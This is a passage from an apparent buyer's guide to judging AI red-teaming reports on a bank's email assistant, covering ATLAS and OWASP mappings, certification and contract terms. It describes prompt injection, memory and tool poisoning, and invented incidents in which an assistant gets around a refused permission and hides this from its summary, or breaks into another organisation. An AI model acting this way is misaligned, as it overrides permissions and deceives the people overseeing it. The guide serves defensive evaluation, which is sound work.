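| Planting instructions in an agent's memory | AML.T0080.000 Memory | 30 September 2025 |
| Moving from one AI system to others | AML.TA0015 Lateral Movement, a tactic | 27 October 2025 |
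| Controlling a victim's agent from outside | AML.T0108 AI Agent | 30 January 2026 |
| Poisoning the tools an agent uses | AML.T0110 AI Agent Tool Poisoning | 30 March 2026 |

The last entry explicitly includes servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools.

Attacks between agents are harder to map to ATLAS. MITRE has put its newer agent techniques in the range AML.T0081 to AML.T0115, but none is named for messages or delegation between agents. OWASP covers these attacks under ASI07, Insecure Inter-Agent Communication. If a compromised scheduling agent sends the email assistant a false instruction, a mapper can use AML.T0051.001 because the text arrived in content the model read. That code is correct, but it doesn't record that the assistant trusted the sender, which is probably what the supplier needs to fix.

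Coverage charts can fall behind quickly. Gray Swan's *Atlas map* (2026), a coverage chart from a company that sells AI red teaming, came out four days after MITRE's OpenClaw report. Its stated basis is an ATLAS release from October 2025 with 14 tactics, while the current one has 16, so even a perfect score on it couldn't include the techniques MITRE dated to January. OpenClaw's *MITRE ATLAS framework* (2026), the project's own threat model, was a draft on 4 February, one day after the last of the four cases. Its maintainers sensibly ask readers to report new threats and propose attack chains, so the list can grow beyond what ATLAS already included.

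Testers can reduce this gap by setting aside time for attacks that don't start from a framework entry and keeping a row for findings without a label. The entry might read "no exact match in ATLAS 2026.07; nearest is AML.T0051.001, but the sender was a trusted agent". If a long campaign against a new kind of agent produces no unlabeled findings, the buyer can ask whether the testers worked only from the framework.

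Testing only techniques that criminals have already used is also risky. MITRE rated Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation as Demonstrated in its February report and as Realized in the July release. A supplier that tested only Realized techniques in February would have skipped an attack that real attackers were using by July.

### Agents that cause harm without an attacker

An agent can do damage when nobody is attacking it, and the two frameworks differ most here. Using an assistant much like the one in this example, CSET argues that a tool for tricking the assistant into leaking data by email doesn't fully represent the risk of the same assistant destroying a company's systems on its own. The first case involves a malicious attacker, while the second involves ordinary users.

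ATLAS has no obvious entry for harm caused by an AI agent that nobody hijacked. The descriptions of all 16 tactics begin with the words "The adversary is", and even the entry that discusses an agent's autonomy, Deploy AI Agent, is written from the attacker's perspective. It covers attackers who launch their own agents inside a victim's network, and MITRE notes there that the agent's autonomy means a loss of control for the adversary.

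OWASP has two suitable entries. Excessive Agency (LLM03:2026) applies whether or not somebody exploits the fault, while Rogue Agents (ASI10) requires an agent that acts on its own account and conceals it. Two invented incidents show the difference from the original finding:

| What the assistant did | OWASP entries | ATLAS techniques |
|---|---|---|
| Followed a hidden message and sent a record to an outsider | LLM01, LLM02, LLM03, ASI01, ASI02 | Six |
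| Answered a complaint and attached another customer's file by mistake | LLM02, LLM03, arguably ASI02 | None |
| Was refused permission to email a record, sent it in a calendar invitation instead and left this out of its summary | LLM02, LLM03, ASI02, ASI10 | None |

*All LLM codes are from the 2026 edition.*

In the second and third incidents, the assistant's tools allowed everything it did, but it exceeded what the user or the company had authorised. Technical permissions don't always reflect those limits. The third incident belongs under ASI10 because the assistant worked around a refusal and hid that it had done so. The second looks like an ordinary error, and calling it rogue behaviour would suggest an intention that the record doesn't show.

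Some cases are harder to classify. Suppose a company tests its agent's hacking skills in a misconfigured environment that was meant to be closed, and the agent breaks into another organisation. The victim could describe the break-in with MITRE's techniques, because it had an intruder. For the company running the agent, LLM03 fits better, because the agent could reach systems that the test should have closed off. Somebody would have to read the logs to decide whether ASI10 also applied.

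ATLAS can still help with a weakness that has no ATLAS code. For example, MITRE recommends human approval of an agent's actions as one mitigation for OpenClaw, and this could prevent a mistake as well as an attack. The larger problem is that testing can miss such a weakness. A probe is a prepared attack, so a supplier can run one for every ATLAS tactic without ever observing how the assistant handles ordinary work.

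The supplier can test this by giving the assistant ordinary tasks, some with an obstacle such as a missing file or a refused permission, and comparing every logged action with what the user authorised. If it finds three unauthorised actions in 300 tasks, the best estimate of the rate is 1%, though three events are too few to make it precise. At that rate, if the bank's staff gave the assistant 2,000 similar tasks a day, it would take about 20 unauthorised actions a day, and the security team would have no attacker to block.

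## How a buyer can judge a mapped report

The bank's analyst can't look for all of these weaknesses in two weeks, but can work out fairly quickly how far the supplier's report applies to the bank. Seven questions are enough for a first review. A bad answer to an early question can make the later ones pointless, so the order matters:

1. Is the system in the report the one on offer?
2. Do the raw findings behind three of the labels fit those labels?
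3. Which editions of the frameworks do the codes come from?
4. How many attempts did the tester make, and what counted as a success?
5. What did the supplier leave out?
6. What has the supplier fixed, and has anyone retested the fixes?
7. Who did the testing, and who paid?

### Matching the system and reading the findings

The analyst first compares the supplier's description of the tested system with the order form. *Response to Consultation*, by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), is a good guide to what to compare. AIUC certifies and insures AI agents, and it wrote the response for the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The list in the response includes the model version, the developer's instructions, document sources, memory, tools, permissions, transaction limits and the points where a person must approve an action.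 AIUC warns that an assessment of the underlying model alone "cannot establish whether this configured deployment is appropriately controlled".

The report can still be useful if the two systems differ. If the bank will use the same tools with a newer model, the findings still show what a successful attack could reach, and only the success rate needs retesting. But if the supplier can't name the system it tested, the analyst should pause the review until it can.

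For the second question, the analyst should choose the three labels, because a supplier would offer its tidiest ones. Good choices are the entry the bank worries about most, the entry with the most findings, and an entry the supplier marks as passed. For the passed entry, the analyst asks to see some of the failed attacks to judge whether the testers tried hard.

The raw record should show what the system read, which tools it called and with what values, whose permissions it used, and what happened. AIUC recommends relying on such records rather than on the model's account of its reasoning, which may not match the steps it took. For example, the account may state that the model refused a suspicious message, while the tool log shows that it had already looked up a customer's record.

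Three labels are a small sample. If a third of the labels in a report are wrong, three picked at random will include at least one wrong label about 70% of the time. If only one in twenty is wrong, the chance falls to 14%. The check is therefore likely to catch a careless mapping but miss an occasional error. If one of the three is wrong, the analyst should ask for more.

Buyers can answer the third question in a minute, because the title printed beside LLM03 identifies the edition. They need not reject a report this autumn for using an older edition, as long as the supplier states which one it used.

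### Attempts, exclusions and fixes

The analyst can't weigh a row marked "passed" without knowing the number of attempts and the definition of success. The supplier should be able to state both in one line, along with who or what judged the results. If it can't, it probably doesn't know how its own tool's results are determined.

A supplier can leave out tests, and it can also leave out findings it closed because it considered the risk acceptable. Most buyers ask about untested entries, tools and routes, but fewer ask about these closed findings. Suppose the supplier's other customers are small shops, where anyone on the service team may see any order. The supplier could reasonably have accepted that the assistant opens every customer's record. The bank can't accept that, but it will learn of the decision only if it asks for a list of closed findings with the reasons.

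For each fix, the analyst needs to know what the supplier changed, which build contains the change, and on which build someone repeated the attack. If the retest was on build 4.3 and the bank will receive 4.5, the supplier should repeat the attack on 4.5.

The supplier usually pays for the testing, whether its own staff or an outside firm does it, so payment alone doesn't discredit a result. A buyer learns more by asking who chose the scope, whether the supplier could edit the report before customers saw it, and whether the tester also sells a product that fixes the problems it finds. The supplier's own staff may find more flaws than outsiders because they know the code, but they work for a company that wants to make the sale.

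### OWASP's criteria for testers

In February 2026, OWASP published *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling*, a guide for companies choosing a testing firm or tool. The bank can use the same criteria to judge whoever tested the supplier's product. OWASP says the guide helps buyers tell meaningful testing from superficial "jailbreak-only" offerings. A tester who tries only jailbreaks would find out whether the email assistant can be rude, but not whether it will send a customer's record to a stranger.

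Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder* describes the signs OWASP tells buyers to look for. Good testers run reproducible attacks over several turns of conversation. They write tests for the particular system, find previously unreported problems, and have a person check every serious finding. Weak testers pass off stock jailbreak collections as their own work, promise one-click testing or complete coverage, or check only the model's text and not its tool calls.

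OWASP has separate criteria for simple and advanced systems:

| | Simple systems | Advanced systems |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Chatbots, internal assistants, systems that answer from company documents | Agents that call tools, systems built on the Model Context Protocol, several agents working together |
| Attacks to try | Long hostile conversations, posing as different people, attacks on document search | Manipulated tool calls, planted memories, messages between agents, getting a user's agent to call an administrator's tools |
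| Things to measure | How often jailbreaks and bypasses work, how often the model invents facts, how serious leaks are | How often the agent makes unsafe or mistaken tool calls, how often one agent corrupts another |

For advanced systems, OWASP's guide also requires, at a minimum, that the tester track what the system remembers from one session to the next. A tool that starts every probe with a clean conversation can't meet this requirement.

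Help Net Security says that OWASP wants reports to tie technical failures to their effect on the business, and wants logs detailed enough to replay a multi-step attack. OWASP also warns against scores given without an explanation of how they were calculated. Help Net Security's account doesn't list framework codes among the signs of good testing, and a chart with a tick in all ten rows looks a lot like the promise of complete coverage that OWASP warns about.

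*OWASP “Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0”* (2026), by the German testing firm usd, raises three objections to the guide. One is that the division into simple and advanced systems is too broad, because even a plain chatbot may handle sensitive data or trigger actions. The bank should therefore go by what the product can do, whatever the supplier calls it.

The testers at usd also think OWASP gives too much prominence to automated tools. Their firm sells tests by people, so this view calls for some caution, although OWASP's own requirement for human checks on serious findings supports it. Finally, they say the guide neglects the websites, apps and servers around the model. These matter because an attacker who can log in to the assistant's administration page doesn't need a hidden message. OWASP does cover them elsewhere, in its guide to testing AI systems,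 which includes conventional security testing as one of three strategies.

### Two suppliers compared

In this invented comparison, the bank has reports on two email assistants:

| | Supplier A | Supplier B |
|---|---|---|
| System tested | A bare model, with no instructions, tools or documents | The product on sale, with all its tools |
| OWASP entries tested | All ten | LLM01, LLM02, LLM03 and LLM10 (2026 edition) |
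| Attempts | 30 standard probes per entry | 200 per entry, many written for this product |
| Result | All passed, no successful attacks | Six findings |
| Fixes | None | Five fixed and retested, one open |
| Tester | A's own staff, using a free tool | An outside firm, paid by B |

Five of the ten green rows in A's chart are not evidence of security, which matters when comparing it with B's chart of four rows with problems and six blanks. LLM03, LLM08 and LLM09 had to come out green because the bare model had no tools to misuse, no hidden text to reveal and no document store from which to fetch the wrong document. Prompts also can't establish whether a system has the problems covered by LLM04 and LLM05.

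The remaining five rows each have only part of the necessary evidence. Under prompt injection, for example, A tested text that a user types, but no emails. Its report supports the modest claim that the model resisted a small set of known prompts. That is a reason to prefer this model over one that failed the same probes, but it shows very little about A's product.

A vendor might add up the rows in its report and advertise "0 successes in 300 attempts". If all 300 attempts belonged to a single test, that result would put the success rate below about 1%. Here they are split across ten different tests, with 30 attempts each, so the 1% limit applies only to the average. If injection worked 9% of the time, which 30 failed attempts can't rule out, and nothing else ever worked, the average would be only 0.9%.

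B's report supports stronger claims about fewer entries. Testers attacked the product the bank would buy, found six flaws, and confirmed that the attacks behind five of them no longer work. The six findings don't show that B's product is weaker than A's, because nobody looked for the same flaws in A's. B's report doesn't cover the other six entries. The bank also still has to ask whether the retests used new attacks or only the old ones.

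The bank can also ask how many flaws the testers probably missed. If two testers worked independently, a method that biologists use to count fish gives a rough answer:

estimated total = (flaws the first tester found × flaws the second found) ÷ flaws both found

Suppose one tester found five flaws, the other found four, and three were the same. Together they found six different flaws, and the estimated total is 5 × 4 ÷ 3, or about 7, so perhaps one remains. If they had found four and three with only one in common, they would again have six, but the estimate would be 12. The formula assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find, but some are much harder, so the real total is probably higher. The estimate is also very rough with numbers this small. Still, if two testers keep finding different flaws, there are probably more to find.

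B's open finding could decide the purchase, because the assistant in this example can share a folder through a public link without anyone's approval. The finding matters much less if B can switch off link sharing for the bank. If B can't, and won't give a date for a fix, the bank would have to accept a known way for its data to leak if it buys.

A could still be the better purchase for reasons that don't depend on its ten green rows. Its assistant might only draft replies, with no access to customer records and no way to send anything, so a successful injection would produce a bad draft for an employee to delete. Even if poorly tested, such a product may be safer than a well-tested one that can do more harm. A might also let the bank test the real product for a month, and its testers might find nothing serious. Or the bank might care most about wrong answers to customers, an entry B never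 tested.

### Other evidence to set beside the report

| Evidence | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Mapped test report | Which attacks worked on the tested system | Attacks nobody tried, and differences in the buyer's setup |
| Architecture and permission review | The worst that a hijacked or mistaken assistant could do | Whether the controls work as drawn |
| The buyer's own test | How the product behaves with the buyer's settings | Attacks beyond the buyer's skill or time |
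| Incident history | What has gone wrong in real use, and how the supplier responded | Incidents nobody noticed |
| Certification | That an outsider checked a defined set of controls | Anything outside the certificate's scope |

If the bank has time for only one of these besides the report, the permission review is probably the best choice. It needs no attack skills, and its main result holds however cleverly an attacker words the message. The analyst lists every tool, what it can reach, and what happens if the model uses it at the worst possible moment. OWASP's *AISVS*, a set of testable security requirements for AI systems, can provide the checklist. OWASP presents it as the source of detailed controls for the risks in its two top-ten lists, so it gives the bank more specific requirements to check than the lists do.

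The bank can run a small test of its own. With the supplier's written permission, two employees could create fictional customer records, connect the tools the bank plans to use and send fifty hostile emails over a few days. One leaked record would be enough reason to delay the purchase. If no records leaked, the bank would at least know that the obvious attacks fail in its own setup.

For incident history, AIUC suggests classifying incidents and near misses by source of failure, consequence, how and how quickly each was detected, the control that limited the loss, and the correction. A supplier that can provide these details for two near misses may be a better choice than one that reports no incidents, because it evidently keeps logs and reads them. A product on sale for three months has little incident history.

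### AIUC-1 and the STAR registry

AIUC launched its AIUC-1 standard in 2025. It has more than 50 controls in six domains: security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society. The standard has included framework categories from the start. Control B001, as reproduced by LatticeFlow, requires qualified third parties to test the system against hostile inputs, in line with "a recognized adversarial threat taxonomy". ATLAS would be an obvious choice, so a certified supplier may well have mapped its findings already.

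Sigman (2026), in *What is AIUC-1?*, describes the process from the perspective of Schellman, an audit firm that performs these assessments. It usually takes four to eight weeks:

1. The supplier chooses which agents to certify, often starting with the riskiest.
2. AIUC looks for gaps in the supplier's policies, documents and safeguards, and helps to close them.
3. AIUC attacks the system and tests for prompt injection, data leaks, unsafe tool calls, invented facts and harmful output.
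4. An auditor examines the evidence and decides whether the agent meets the standard.

The certificate therefore describes the agent after the repairs, which is the version a buyer wants to know about. But the bank won't learn from it how many gaps there were, and AIUC tests a system it helped prepare.

The auditor mostly checks controls. According to Sensiba (2026), an accounting firm accredited for this work, auditors review production code, configuration and logs, while AIUC runs thousands of hostile prompts. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes BSI's role as auditing policies, processes and operational controls.

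AIUC gives the example of an agent that might issue an unauthorised refund. The supplier shows how it restricts the agent's tools (control D003.1), limits the number or value of transactions (D003.2) and records tool calls (D003.3). A tester then tries to make the agent act outside its authority (D004.1). This combination is stronger evidence than a test report alone because the reader can see both the restrictions and the result of trying to break them. AIUC adds that the institution buying the agent, not the assessor, decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

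OWASP's *AIUC-1* (2026) maps AIUC-1 to the Agentic Top 10 in both directions, so a buyer can start from an OWASP risk and find the matching AIUC-1 controls. It also lists eight priority areas where AIUC-1 may need new or broader requirements, including agent identity, containing an agent while it runs, and proof of where components came from. A certified agent can therefore still have a weakness under ASI03 or ASI04. The bank can ask which version of AIUC-1 the supplier's certificate uses and whether that version closes those gaps.

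Since June 2026, suppliers have been able to show their AIUC-1 certificate in the STAR registry, the Cloud Security Alliance's public list of providers' security and privacy controls. A company with both a STAR listing and the certificate can add a trustmark to the listing (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026). The alliance describes no further test of its own, so the trustmark makes the certificate easier to find but adds no new evidence. The alliance and MITRE are among the contributors to AIUC-1.

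A buyer who reads only the registry may not learn which product the certificate covers. Cloud Security Alliance's *Listings for UiPath* (2026) describes AIUC-1 as verifying "a specific AI system or product" but doesn't name one in that description. UiPath, which sells automation software, lists its certified products in its own announcement as Agents, Autopilot and a tool for extracting data from documents. The announcement reports tests in more than 2,000 risk scenarios, but not how many attacks succeeded. UiPath also helped write the AIUC-1 standard.

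Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* is the most useful critique for buyers because it covers what they should do. Zeltser notes that AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. The supplier chooses both the auditor and the agent. He compares this arrangement to that of credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which were paid by the companies they rated.

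AIUC's founders reply that losses on certified agents would cost their own insurance business money. That gives AIUC a real incentive to test properly, but only for losses it insures. If the bank's customers lose their privacy and no policy covers the harm, AIUC loses little beyond its reputation.

Zeltser advises buyers to treat the audit report as useful evidence, to check which agent, tools, model versions and data flows it covers, and to ask for the results of the latest quarterly test. He also recommends looking more closely at the safety and society domains, where a supplier can meet some requirements with documents alone.

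He also objects that no outside body accredits the auditors. In October 2026, AIUC partnered with the AICPA, the established American accountants' organisation that governs SOC 2, a widely used report on a service company's general controls. The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) reports that the two launched a combined offering. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports their claim that it is the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk of AI agents. But in November Sensiba still described AIUC as the accrediting body, so the partnership doesn't seem to have changed who accredits the auditors.

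### Contract terms that keep the evidence current

The contract can require the supplier to keep testing as the product changes, and to share the results. The periods in this table are invented starting points for negotiation:

| Subject | What the bank asks for | A fair allowance for the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of changes | Thirty days' notice of a new model version, tool or wider permission | Urgent security fixes can go in at once, with notice within two working days |
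| Retests | The fixed set of attacks after every model change, and new attacks after any new tool or wider permission | Only the affected parts need a new test |
| Access to findings | A summary of every new high-severity finding within five working days, and the full record on request | Working attack messages can wait until the fix is out |
| Time limits for fixes | For high severity, block the harm within 7 days, then fix and retest within 30 | More time if the temporary block stays on |
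| Missed deadlines | The bank can switch off the affected tool, or leave without a penalty | A short period to put things right first |

A supplier that builds on another company's model may not get thirty days' notice itself. If it can't keep the model at a fixed version, it can promise to pass on the host's notice within two working days.

The contract also has to define which changes require a retest. AIUC's list includes changes to the model, its safety settings, instructions, document sources, tools, permissions, approval thresholds, memory and hosting, as well as serious incidents and new kinds of threat. Taken literally, the list would require a retest even after the supplier corrects a spelling mistake in the assistant's instructions. AIUC prefers a targeted reassessment where the supplier can show that the rest of the system is unaffected.

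If a new adaptive test takes two people three days, a supplier that changes its product twice a month would spend 144 days of staff time a year testing every change this way. It would either raise its price or quietly ignore the clause. Rerunning a fixed set of attacks is mostly automatic, so the supplier can do that after every change.

Separating the temporary block from the full fix also makes the deadline realistic. A supplier may need weeks to redesign how the assistant looks up customers, but it can usually turn off email to outside addresses in an afternoon. The contract should also define the severity levels, because otherwise the supplier can get more time by rating a finding medium.

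### When the supplier won't share the details

Suppliers often have good reasons to refuse a buyer's request for the full findings. An attack message that still works can be used against every other customer. Logs may contain personal data or show how another customer has set up the product. The outside tester may treat its methods as a trade secret, and the supplier's lawyers may worry that a written list of known flaws could be used against the supplier in a lawsuit.

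A supplier may have good reasons to withhold the attack text, the logs and the design of its defences. But it would not help an attacker much to know the number of attempts, the definition of success, the build number, the test dates or which entries were not tested. A supplier that won't share even those facts is probably hiding how little it tested.

For the rest, the two sides can usually find a compromise:

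- The supplier shows the full records on a shared screen, under a confidentiality agreement, and the analyst takes notes but no copies.
- The supplier removes the attack text but leaves the route, the tool calls and the result, which is enough to check a label.
- The supplier releases the details of each flaw thirty days after fixing it.
- The outside tester confirms the scope, the number of attempts and the open findings in a signed letter sent directly to the bank.
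- The supplier runs its attack messages in the bank's own test setup and shares only the results.

The shared screen works well for checking three labels, because the analyst can choose them during the call and the supplier has no time to prepare. The last option is the most useful to the bank because it also shows whether the results apply to the system the bank will use, which is the first question in the review.
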